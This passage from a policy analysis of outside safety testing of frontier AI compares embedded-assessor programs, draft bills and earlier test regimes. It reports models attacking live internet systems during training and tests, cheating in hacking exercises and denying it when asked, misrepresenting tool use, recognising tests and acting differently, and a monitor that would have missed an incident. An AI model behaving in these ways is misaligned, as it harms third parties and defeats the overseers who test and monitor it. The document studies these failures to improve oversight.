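The July count found six harmful runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. A rate of harm should instead be based only on runs in which the model could reach the internet and had a reason to attack something, and there were probably far fewer of those. The search also missed a group of runs with internet access, which Anthropic noticed only while gathering records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Preparing for that outside investigation therefore helped uncover the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about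 481 million records and found no other case as severe.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it called them closer to operational failures, because Claude kept describing the internet as a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward that belief and that they had pursued their task recklessly. Researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run with clearer evidence that the systems were real, and the model stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what the model had written.

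Anthropic's tests before release had not warned of misbehavior this serious. The company has since built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, in which that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. The improvement is hard to interpret because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated. One of the company's new monitoring systems would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the incident as a simulation.

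UK AISI also had an incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test, after testers had deliberately given it access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute reported this on August 4. It counted 19 instances of attempted attacks by Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to a headline on Constellation Research's *OpenAI* page. CNN and The Indian Express later reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar intrusions by their models, so the problem was not limited to one company's faulty setup.

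Anthropic responded by hardening its test environments, adding monitoring and setting requirements for partners that run unreleased models without safeguards. It also gave METR at least eight weeks to investigate all four incidents and allowed employees to share confidential information.

In its August statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that a forthcoming model might cross the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Under OpenAI's new rules, monitoring software alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff must stop the run unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused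 AI training for two weeks* (2026). A model could therefore continue training for up to an hour after the software detected a problem.

Despite these changes, in another lapse, a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That is far faster than before, but the 35 seconds are counted only from when a person or an automated system gives the order. OpenAI also introduced safety cases, and reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release.

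Testing a nearly finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses this case to argue for giving outside assessors the same access as employees. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, adds that a company's own monitoring and procedures can matter as much as the model, and that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Apollo would gain work from such a policy, but the known incidents support its main point because they all happened before release or in special tests that ordinary users never see.

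### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for every frontier company to admit embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators with continuing access. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and employee-like access to internal tools. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should have no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, on terms that allow less access and more limited publication.

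In an earlier review of Anthropic's work, in 2025, METR relied on internal documents, written answers and interviews. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a later project in which four developers gave METR their most capable internal models and approved which private facts it could publish. The new arrangement lets assessors look for evidence themselves instead of depending only on what the company selects.

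METR decides what its reports conclude, and Anthropic cannot veto them (see also Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). Anthropic can require redactions, which it says are narrow. The first major test of that claim came on November 5, when METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

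METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster, which is a plausible safety reason as well as a commercial one. But METR said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second reader would be most useful for such evidence, but the public has to trust METR's judgment on it, even where experts might disagree.

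An outside reader with private access can correct a company's public account. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the company's report gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

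In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public text, and released a second review to cover the changes. This outside review affected the report, but there is no sign that it affected a decision to train or release a model.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Anthropic's pledge on September 12 and promised employee-level access. The program OpenAI announced on November 16 is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit research laboratory), and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models).

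METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Apollo will examine whether models try to undermine human control and whether OpenAI would notice. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz says in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that Goodfire's role resembles contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

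The published terms of three arrangements show how much "embedded" can vary.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | A handful of models, selected tests, past records and safety case documents |
| What the company can keep out | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding because it is unfavorable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
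| What the assessor can say about limits | Whether redactions mattered to its findings | How redactions and refused confirmations affect its conclusions | What access it requested and was refused, and whether redactions mattered |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms unusually clearly. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part, and it decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. Transluce will examine at least one internal-only model but may publish results only about models that OpenAI has already released. The 2026 incidents involved several unreleased models, so this restriction keeps some of the most relevant evidence from the public.

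The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, including parts the public cannot see, and also hears disputes. The committee is, however, part of the organization being assessed.

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wanted time to fix problems first. Such a delay is normal for a security flaw that attackers could use, but it is less justified for a finding about the company's management, because publicity may be what gets the problem fixed.

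Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule guards against rumor, but it gives OpenAI influence over claims that only its staff can support. Apollo may disclose when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the arrangement.

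NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes safety researchers who say the program falls far short of Altman's promise, and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has not kept the promise, but he welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily. Both the criticism and the praise are fair. The program gives outsiders more access than they had a year earlier, when they mostly received models close to release.

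Giving outside assessors access also creates risks for the developer. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed METR's systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information, according to its *Updates* page. A developer therefore has some reason to have assessors work on its own equipment and to limit what they can take away.

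None of these assessors can stop a release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in 2025 and under revision since August 2026, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and the board's safety committee oversees them. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model fell short in alignment tests. OpenAI made that decision itself and could have released the model without breaking any agreement with an assessor.

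### The dismissal of three researchers

On October 9, five weeks before it announced the four assessors, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, adding that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

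The researchers dispute OpenAI's account and accuse it of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety.

The public evidence does not show which account is right. A company that gives outsiders private information needs rules for handling it, and employees can break those rules with good intentions. The company could also use such rules against people who tell evaluators more than it wants. To judge between the accounts, an independent reader would need to see the policies, the messages and the instructions the researchers had received.

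The dispute matters for testing either way, because employees know which experiments failed and which records to ask for, and they may say less to an assessor if they are unsure what could cost them their jobs. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* bars retaliation and protects reports to government agencies, but METR is a private nonprofit. California's 2026 law protects staff who report dangers to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but does not list outside evaluators. Anthropic's agreement with METR on the test incidents is better in this respect because it expressly permits employees to share confidential information.

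### The bills in Congress

Congress is considering whether to replace some of these private agreements with law. On October 16, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed an earlier and stricter bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would bar companies from deploying advanced models unless they took part in a federal evaluation program.

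One dispute is whether evaluators should need a license. Anthropic's draft would not require one. Supporters of licensing can argue that a developer will otherwise favor agreeable evaluators, much as a medical company can choose a review board that it pays. A license would set a minimum standard of skill and independence, and officials could withdraw it. But few organizations can do this work, and strict entry rules might exclude new ones. Licensing would also achieve little if the agency in charge could not tell good evaluators from bad ones.

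The draft would let the government block a model only if it could prove in court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies from arbitrary or political decisions, and the public from losing a useful product because of a vague fear. But the company holds most of the evidence. METR had six people inside Anthropic and still found much of what they saw ambiguous, so a government lawyer with less access would struggle to prove that a catastrophe was imminent. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill puts the burden on the company instead, but this would delay safe models if the evaluators cannot keep up.

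Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. Developers offer the same model in every state, so a single national standard would avoid duplicate reports and conflicting demands. But California's law is one of the few in the United States that make frontier developers report anything, and a federal law that replaced it without imposing equal duties would reduce what officials know. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

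It is unclear which approach can pass. Jay Obernolte was preparing an AI bill in the House in April, but Sam Liccardo declined to co-sponsor it, according to Transformer.

### Signs of capture and threats to leave

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. He objects that some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, that METR shares a research center with some of them, and that it has too few people for the task. His most serious objection is that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR might therefore hesitate to publish a finding that would end the relationship, even if nobody at Anthropic asked it to hold back.

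METR is less dependent on the companies' money. It says it is funded by donations, and it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, although developers have provided free access and computing credits. It discloses its staff's ties and has published unwelcome findings, including new weaknesses in the internal monitoring of both Anthropic and OpenAI. This is some evidence of independence, but outsiders cannot see what an assessor chose not to investigate. Critics now judge METR as an auditor, but in an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it audited companies or provided meaningful oversight.

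Capture, as Carpenter and Moss define it, requires industry to have moved a public policy away from the public interest. A private evaluator that is too close to a developer is a weak check, but it is not a captured regulator. Anthropic's draft bill is a better candidate for capture, because a company is trying to write the rules for its own industry. However, the bill has not become law, and Anthropic agreed to revise part of it after public criticism. It would also add duties that federal law currently lacks, so a critic alleging capture would have to show that it displaced a stronger bill that could have passed.

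There is little evidence that AI developers have threatened to relocate. Reuters reported that in May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave. Lawmakers were still negotiating the Act when he made the first statement, so he may have meant it as pressure, but he was talking about the Act as a whole rather than outside testing. Moving offices would also do little to avoid the Act, because it applies to models sold in the EU wherever the developer is based.

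An easier way for a developer to avoid scrutiny is to keep its strongest model for internal use. Legal duties are lighter for internal models, and Transluce could not publish what it found. Companies have ordinary reasons to hold a model back, including safety, so an unreleased model is not a sign of evasion. But rules that apply mainly at release give companies another reason to delay it.

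## The programs compared, and what carries over to frontier AI

The table sets each program against the four tests of usable safety evidence.

| Program | Exposure | Outcomes defined alike | Comparison | Regulator able to check and act | Who had to report | Public results | A decision the data changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA drone test sites | Yes, for logged flights | Yes | No | Had the power, but no plan for analysis until 2020 | Test sites | Few | Approval of an insurer's flights, 2018 |
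| BEYOND drone program | Partly | Yes | Weak | Partly, with scattered records | Participants who volunteered | Mainly totals | A Choctaw Nation waiver |
| California driverless permits before 2026 | Test miles only | No | No | Partly, with no formal penalty short of suspension | Companies that tested | Yes | Pony.ai's suspension after a crash |
| Arizona's 2015 order | No | No | No | Could suspend tests, but had no routine data | Nobody | None | None |
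| Federal proving grounds | No | No | No | No | Nobody in practice | None | None |
| Standing General Order | No | Yes | Only with mileage from elsewhere | Yes | About 106 companies | Yes, with some details withheld | Fewer reports of minor collisions, 2025 |
| Device trials under an IDE | Yes | Within each trial | Often | Yes | Companies and trial doctors | Mostly after approval | Approval of renal denervation, 2023 |
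| Utah's agreement with Doctronic | Yes | No | With doctors' judgments | Partly | Doctronic | Some | Probably the score thresholds in later agreements |
| EU AI sandboxes | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Yes, on paper | Participants | Summaries | None yet |
| Outside tests of frontier AI | Test runs, rarely actual use | No | Partly, between models | Little power over releases outside the EU | Developers, under contracts and a few laws | Partly, with redactions | Changes to an Anthropic risk report |

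Only device trials come close to passing all four tests, and only when they have a good control group. Other programs produced only part of the evidence they needed. The Standing General Order collected crash reports but not the miles driven, which are needed to calculate crash rates. The drone test sites logged flight hours, but hardly anyone analyzed them.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, propose that anyone using such records to compare companies first write an "evaluation contract" stating what the data measure, how much activity they cover, under what conditions, who recorded them, and what the benchmark is. They also point out that the organization with the fullest data often has the most to gain from the result, as with Waymo's mileage.

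### Why some programs worked

Legally requiring companies to report data matters most for bad news, which they have reason to keep to themselves, but it cannot make a poor measure informative. The federal programs for driverless cars suggest that companies hand over data when the law makes them. The proving grounds program asked for data and received none, while the Standing General Order, which makes crash reporting mandatory, has produced thousands of reports. Cruise paid a fine for omitting the worst part of one crash. But mandatory reporting achieved little at the drone test sites, which had to log almost 15,000 flights, or in California, where companies had to count disengagements that were a poor guide to danger. Some of the best evidence was voluntary, including an insurer's tests of its drones in Virginia, which lasted more than a year and were not required by any law.

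Perhaps a program works when a company must supply data to get something it wants. This fits the insurer, the Choctaw Nation and above all device makers, who generally cannot sell a high-risk device without trial results. It also helps explain why the proving grounds, which offered only a title in return for data, received none. But the reward has to depend on the results. Companies in California had to file disengagement reports, but no permit depended on reaching a particular score. Lens makers could sell their products throughout studies that lasted about a decade, so they had less reason to finish. A company also has little reason to supply more evidence than the regulator demands. For example, few AI medical products were supported by a randomized trial.

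It may also matter whether the regulator has a question and the money to answer it. The FAA paid for tests of drone detection equipment and used the results in performance standards. GAO describes a similar project in which NASA paid the New York and Virginia test sites to study how drones avoid other aircraft, so that NASA could recommend minimum standards to the FAA. When the FAA did not pay for research, its officials believed the law barred them from directing it.

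But companies can fund the tests themselves. The FDA told makers of blood pressure devices what kind of trial it wanted, and the companies paid for it. Organizations other than the regulator can also choose the question, as the insurers' institute IIHS did when it used public crash reports to compare Waymo with human drivers. Whoever chooses the question, the regulator still needs time to review what it receives. The FAA asked ASSURE which test data would help it approve drone flights, then lacked the resources to review the trial application.

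The main thing the successful programs share is that the question came before the trial and the company needed the answer. This was true of the insurer's safety case and the later renal denervation trials. Compulsion also helps because it reaches companies that want nothing from the regulator. This is a judgment based on about ten programs that differ in many other ways. For example, the FDA had been judging drug trials for effectiveness since the 1960s, and an AI regulator would start without that experience.

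### Which claims of capture and shopping hold up

| Evidence | Regulatory capture | Jurisdiction shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Shown | None | Uber's move to Arizona in 2016; device companies' past preference for Europe |
| Plausible | Arizona's failure to adopt the NTSB's recommendations; California's weaker demand for safety case evidence; the proposed right-of-way rule for drones | Choice of lenient review boards; drone research moving abroad; Doctronic's choice of Utah; AI developers keeping models internal to avoid scrutiny |
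| Unsupported | Drone test sites' user fees; the 2025 cuts to federal crash reports; the FDA's approval of Medtronic's device; Utah's treatment of Doctronic | A general flight of driverless-car companies from California; AI developers leaving a country to avoid outside tests |

The empty cell for capture partly reflects Carpenter and Moss's demanding standard. Most of the auditors were also looking for something else.

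Allen's *Regulatory Sandboxes* argues that sandboxes invite a subtler form of capture. A regulator that learns about a product mainly from its maker may come to see the product as the maker does. If the regulator also chose the company for its sandbox, it has a stake in the company's success. Allen cites research by Douglas Sarro on Canadian securities regulators, who kept using sandbox tools to oversee crypto trading platforms long after the platforms had nominally left the sandbox. The regulators tended to act on unfamiliar risks only after serious harm to consumers. This makes capture plausible, but a regulator may also be slow because it lacks expertise. Utah's officials are a counterexample, since they tightened Doctronic's terms after outsiders objected.

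Jurisdiction shopping is supported by stronger evidence and can happen without a captured regulator. A company only needs to be able to choose where it tests or who reviews the results. A program for frontier AI should therefore limit that choice even if its officials are trustworthy.

### Where frontier AI differs

Exposure can be measured in flights for drones, miles for cars and patients for medical trials, but AI has no natural unit. A one-line question and a ten-hour programming job can each count as one session, though the job creates far more opportunities for harm. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) defines exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur" and explains that researchers usually have to estimate it from several incomplete sources.

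Some of the substitutes for usage records are crude. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses California's mileage records for driverless cars, but for deepfakes it has to rely on how many people bookmarked the relevant software on GitHub, a code-sharing site. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) finds that AI use is rising substantially faster than incidents. This is weak evidence that each use is becoming safer, because the incident index mixes actual harms with thwarted misuse and lawsuits.

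A developer can also change a model after the test, whether before or after its release. Unlike a company running a device trial, it can often revise the model, its standing instructions or the software around it without asking anyone. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that such changes can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

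A model's behavior can change even while its name stays the same. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior in OpenAI's ChatGPT. For the typical kind, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than between successive models. Changes to the model's standing instructions may explain some of this variation, but a regulator would need to know about those changes too.

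An AI model, unlike a drone or a heart valve, may recognize a test and behave differently. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which was which. If one of each were picked at random, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76 percent of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent. The newest model in each company's range did best, so later models may be better still. Conventional tests can be even easier to spot. In the OpenAI study, GPT-5.2 recognized at least 98.9 percent of the records in every group of conventional tests, and mistook only 5.38 percent of real conversations for tests.

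Reading a model's written reasoning does not reliably show whether it has recognized a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites UK AISI's comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6. The share of tests the model identified when testers asked afterward rose from 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5 to 45.5 percent for Opus 4.6, while the share in which it mentioned being tested without prompting fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent.

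Models that recognize a test do not always behave differently. In *SayDo* (2026), models controlled simulated robots and received some hazardous tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39 percent of the others, so tests could make it look safer than it is. But *SayDo* found that suspecting a test had no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, a model poured a hazardous liquid after reasoning that refusing might be the correct response in a test, but that the testers probably wanted the liquid poured.

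Evaluators can check whether the tasks or the environment reveal to a model that it is being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the institute took tasks that its staff had given to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and ran them in a test environment. If the model still identifies these real tasks as possible tests, the environment is probably the reason. If it identifies only invented tasks this way, the evaluators need more realistic ones.

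Frontier models also have open-ended uses. The FDA approves a device for a stated purpose, and a driverless taxi keeps to certain streets, but people use the same AI model to answer medical questions, write code and run other software. Williams and colleagues tried to cover ordinary use by taking real conversations with an older model and having the new model write the next reply. Where they could compare this method with OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts, and the rate of a misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92 percent of the time. The difficult prompts did so 54 percent of the time.

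The forecasts could still be badly wrong. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases of this per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. Old conversations also leave out uses that only the new model's abilities make possible.

Testing can itself cause harm, as the break-ins of 2026 showed. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model in its analysis sometimes broke the rules of the institute's hacking exercises. When staff accidentally made one exercise impossible to solve, the model attempting it ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's test system. This set off a security alert but did no damage. Cheating also spoils the evidence, because a model that steals an answer can look more capable than it is.

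A test with live systems may cause the harm evaluators want to forecast, but the tested model may easily recognize an artificial test. Williams and colleagues had another AI model imitate the files, programs and network services that the tested model would have used. When the imitating model had access to the original records and code, a third model could pick out the real session only about half the time. The method worked for programming tasks inside OpenAI, where the researchers had unusually complete records.

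Location matters less for AI than for the older technologies. Uber had to truck its cars to Arizona, but an AI developer can give an evaluator in another country access to a model over the internet. A developer seeking lighter oversight is therefore more likely to choose a lenient evaluator, or keep the model internal, than to test it somewhere else.

Borders still limit who can inspect a model. As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no Chinese model that outsiders had tested before release, and noted that data and export laws can keep foreign evaluators out. Joint testing programs across countries are also hard to run. Allen describes one in which financial regulators tried to let companies test products in several countries at once. Of 38 applications, 9 passed the assessment and 2 reached live testing.

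### What a thousand clean tests permit

Suppose evaluators give a model 1,000 independent chances to do something dangerous, such as attacking a computer other than its assigned target, and it never does. By the rule of three, the rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent per attempt. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) suggests multiplying the rate by the number of attempts to estimate how many dangerous acts would occur in use. At 0.3 percent, a million attempts would lead to 3,000.

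| True rate of dangerous acts | Chance that 1,000 tests are all clean | Dangerous acts expected in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 1,000 | 5% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 100 |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 1 |

The test would usually catch the most dangerous of these models. It would seldom distinguish the other two, although one would commit a hundred times as many dangerous acts as the other. To lower the upper bound on the rate of dangerous acts to one in a million attempts, evaluators would need about 3 million tests with no dangerous act. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that safety tests typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in service handle billions a day.

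Even the 0.3 percent bound may be too low. If the 1,000 tests are 50 scenarios repeated 20 times each, and a model nearly always does the same thing in the same scenario, the evaluators have closer to 50 independent tests, and the bound is about 6 percent.

A model that recognizes tests can weaken the result just as much. Suppose it recognizes 900 of the 1,000 tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 100 tests provide evidence about real use, so the bound on dangerous acts there is 3 percent, or 30,000 in a million attempts. If the model recognizes every test, the clean record provides no evidence about real use.

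Better methods can extract more information from each test. Jones and colleagues estimate how likely each question is to produce a harmful answer, instead of only recording whether it did so once. They then extrapolate from the riskiest questions. They used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. The method assumes that people will ask the same kinds of questions in real use as in the test.

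Evaluators can also look for tests that dangerous models usually fail and acceptable ones usually pass. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, imagines a skilled attempt to provoke harm that works on 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If the attempt fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. Getting the same reduction from ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 clean results if the harm occurs once in 1,000 prompts in a dangerous model and half as often in an acceptable one. A test that separates the two groups this well is hard to find because nobody has a set of frontier models already known to be dangerous or acceptable to try it on.

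### Terms for a frontier AI test site

A frontier AI test site would be an institution more than a place. A government would authorize it to arrange tests before a developer releases a model or uses it widely internally, since the 2026 break-ins involved unreleased models. Its terms could borrow from what worked in other programs.

The regulator would set the question, the method and the pass mark before the tests began, as the Virginia drone site did. One question might be whether a model with access to a simulated internet attacks systems outside its assigned target more than once in 10,000 runs. If it made no such attacks in 30,000 independent runs, the regulator could rule out a higher rate under the tested conditions with 95 percent confidence. For rarer harms, the regulator would have to rely on a safety case that combined tests with other evidence, such as limits on which systems the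 model can access.

Fixing the question in advance also makes failure harder to hide. Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that their forecasts would be more accurate than simply assuming misbehavior rates would stay the same. Overall, the forecasts were not more accurate, and the researchers reported this.

All developers would report incidents on the site's common form. Current laws differ on what counts as an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) explains that the EU's definition of a serious incident depends mainly on actual harm, while California and New York also include some cases of a model deceiving its developer. The site's form would also cover near misses and break-ins that injure nobody. It would record the model version, its tools and permissions, its instructions, what it did, and how the incident was discovered.

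Sidhu and colleagues also ask whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. The form could list the fault once, with the number of times it occurred. People outside the company should also be able to file reports. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

Developers would also report how much people used each model version. They could count conversations, agent runs, and the hours in which an agent could change something outside its workspace. None of these is as good a measure as miles driven, but if every developer used the same units, the site could see whether a type of incident was growing faster than use. It could also compare its forecasts with what happened after release.

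Evaluators would have independent access to the raw records. The Cruise case showed the danger of relying on a company's presentation, and a model's account is no safer to rely on. UK AISI found that models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often left it out of their written reasoning. Evaluators therefore need logs of a model's actions as well as its written output.

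The regulator, not the tested company, would assign evaluators from a list of qualified organizations and pay them from a charge on all frontier developers. It would also pass earlier findings to each new evaluator, so that a developer could not escape a bad result by starting again with a new one, as a device company could with review boards. Brundage and colleagues likewise want standard terms that stop developers from shopping for auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They don't endorse a particular way of paying auditors, because there is little evidence about the alternatives.

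Finally, the regulator would tie its release decision to the test result. If the model in the example passed, the developer could release it with internet access. If it failed, the developer could release it only without that access until it passed a new test. An unclear result could lead to a limited release with closer monitoring, much as Utah requires doctors to check the first prescriptions. The permission would expire when the developer changed the model or its tools significantly. In the United States, this would require a new law, because no federal agency can now make a developer delay a release.

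### Objections to the test site

Developers would object that reporting exposes their secrets, and fear of exposure can lead companies to report less. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) proposes that AI regulators learn from European aviation, where the law requires reporting but also removes identifying details and protects those who report from punishment. Regulators could also follow the FDA, which keeps trial data confidential until approval and then publishes a summary. Removing names would protect frontier developers less than airlines, because there are so few developers that readers could often guess which one was involved. The test site would therefore have to combine some developers' figures or delay publishing them.

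Security is a harder problem. A site with access to several companies' unreleased models would attract spies and thieves, and attackers have already stolen an access key from METR. Singh and colleagues add that someone could tamper with the test equipment or the evidence itself. Evaluators could reduce the risk by working on the developer's premises and equipment, so the site never held copies of the models. They would still need tamper-proof logs, because the developer would control the machines that produced the evidence. For a few especially dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons, the site might publish only its decision.

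The site would also be expensive. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. UK AISI alone has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. Allen cites a survey in which almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources their sandboxes needed. It also found that regulators could answer most questions more cheaply by talking to companies, without a live test.

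That is a good argument against using a test site for legal advice. But a regulator cannot learn through conversation how often a model attacks outside computers. The site could control its costs by limiting itself to a few questions about severe harms and leaving common faults to the developers. It should not open until it has enough staff to read what it collects, or it will collect more than it can read, as the FAA did with drone flight logs.

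Large companies could benefit at the expense of small ones. They can afford the staff to deal with evaluators, and investors may treat a place in a government program as an endorsement. Allen raises this concern about sandboxes, which admit some companies and turn others away. The site could apply the same published questions to every model above a set level of ability, and base its fees on revenue. Most small companies would then fall outside the program. A small developer with a frontier model would still face delay, and the largest developers would probably have the most influence over the questions. Publishing draft questions for outside comment would make that influence easier to see.

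The most serious objection is that a pass would create false confidence. California's 50,000-mile requirement for driverless cars shows how little a pass can establish about safety. The site should therefore publish a specific finding instead of a general verdict. For the example above, it would report that this version of the model, with these tools, made no attacks in 30,000 simulated runs, and that its attack rate in such runs is probably below 1 in 10,000. It would also report how often the model recognized that it was being tested. Journalists and customers may still shorten this to "safe", but the regulator could forbid developers from doing so in their advertising, as the FDA does for experimental devices.
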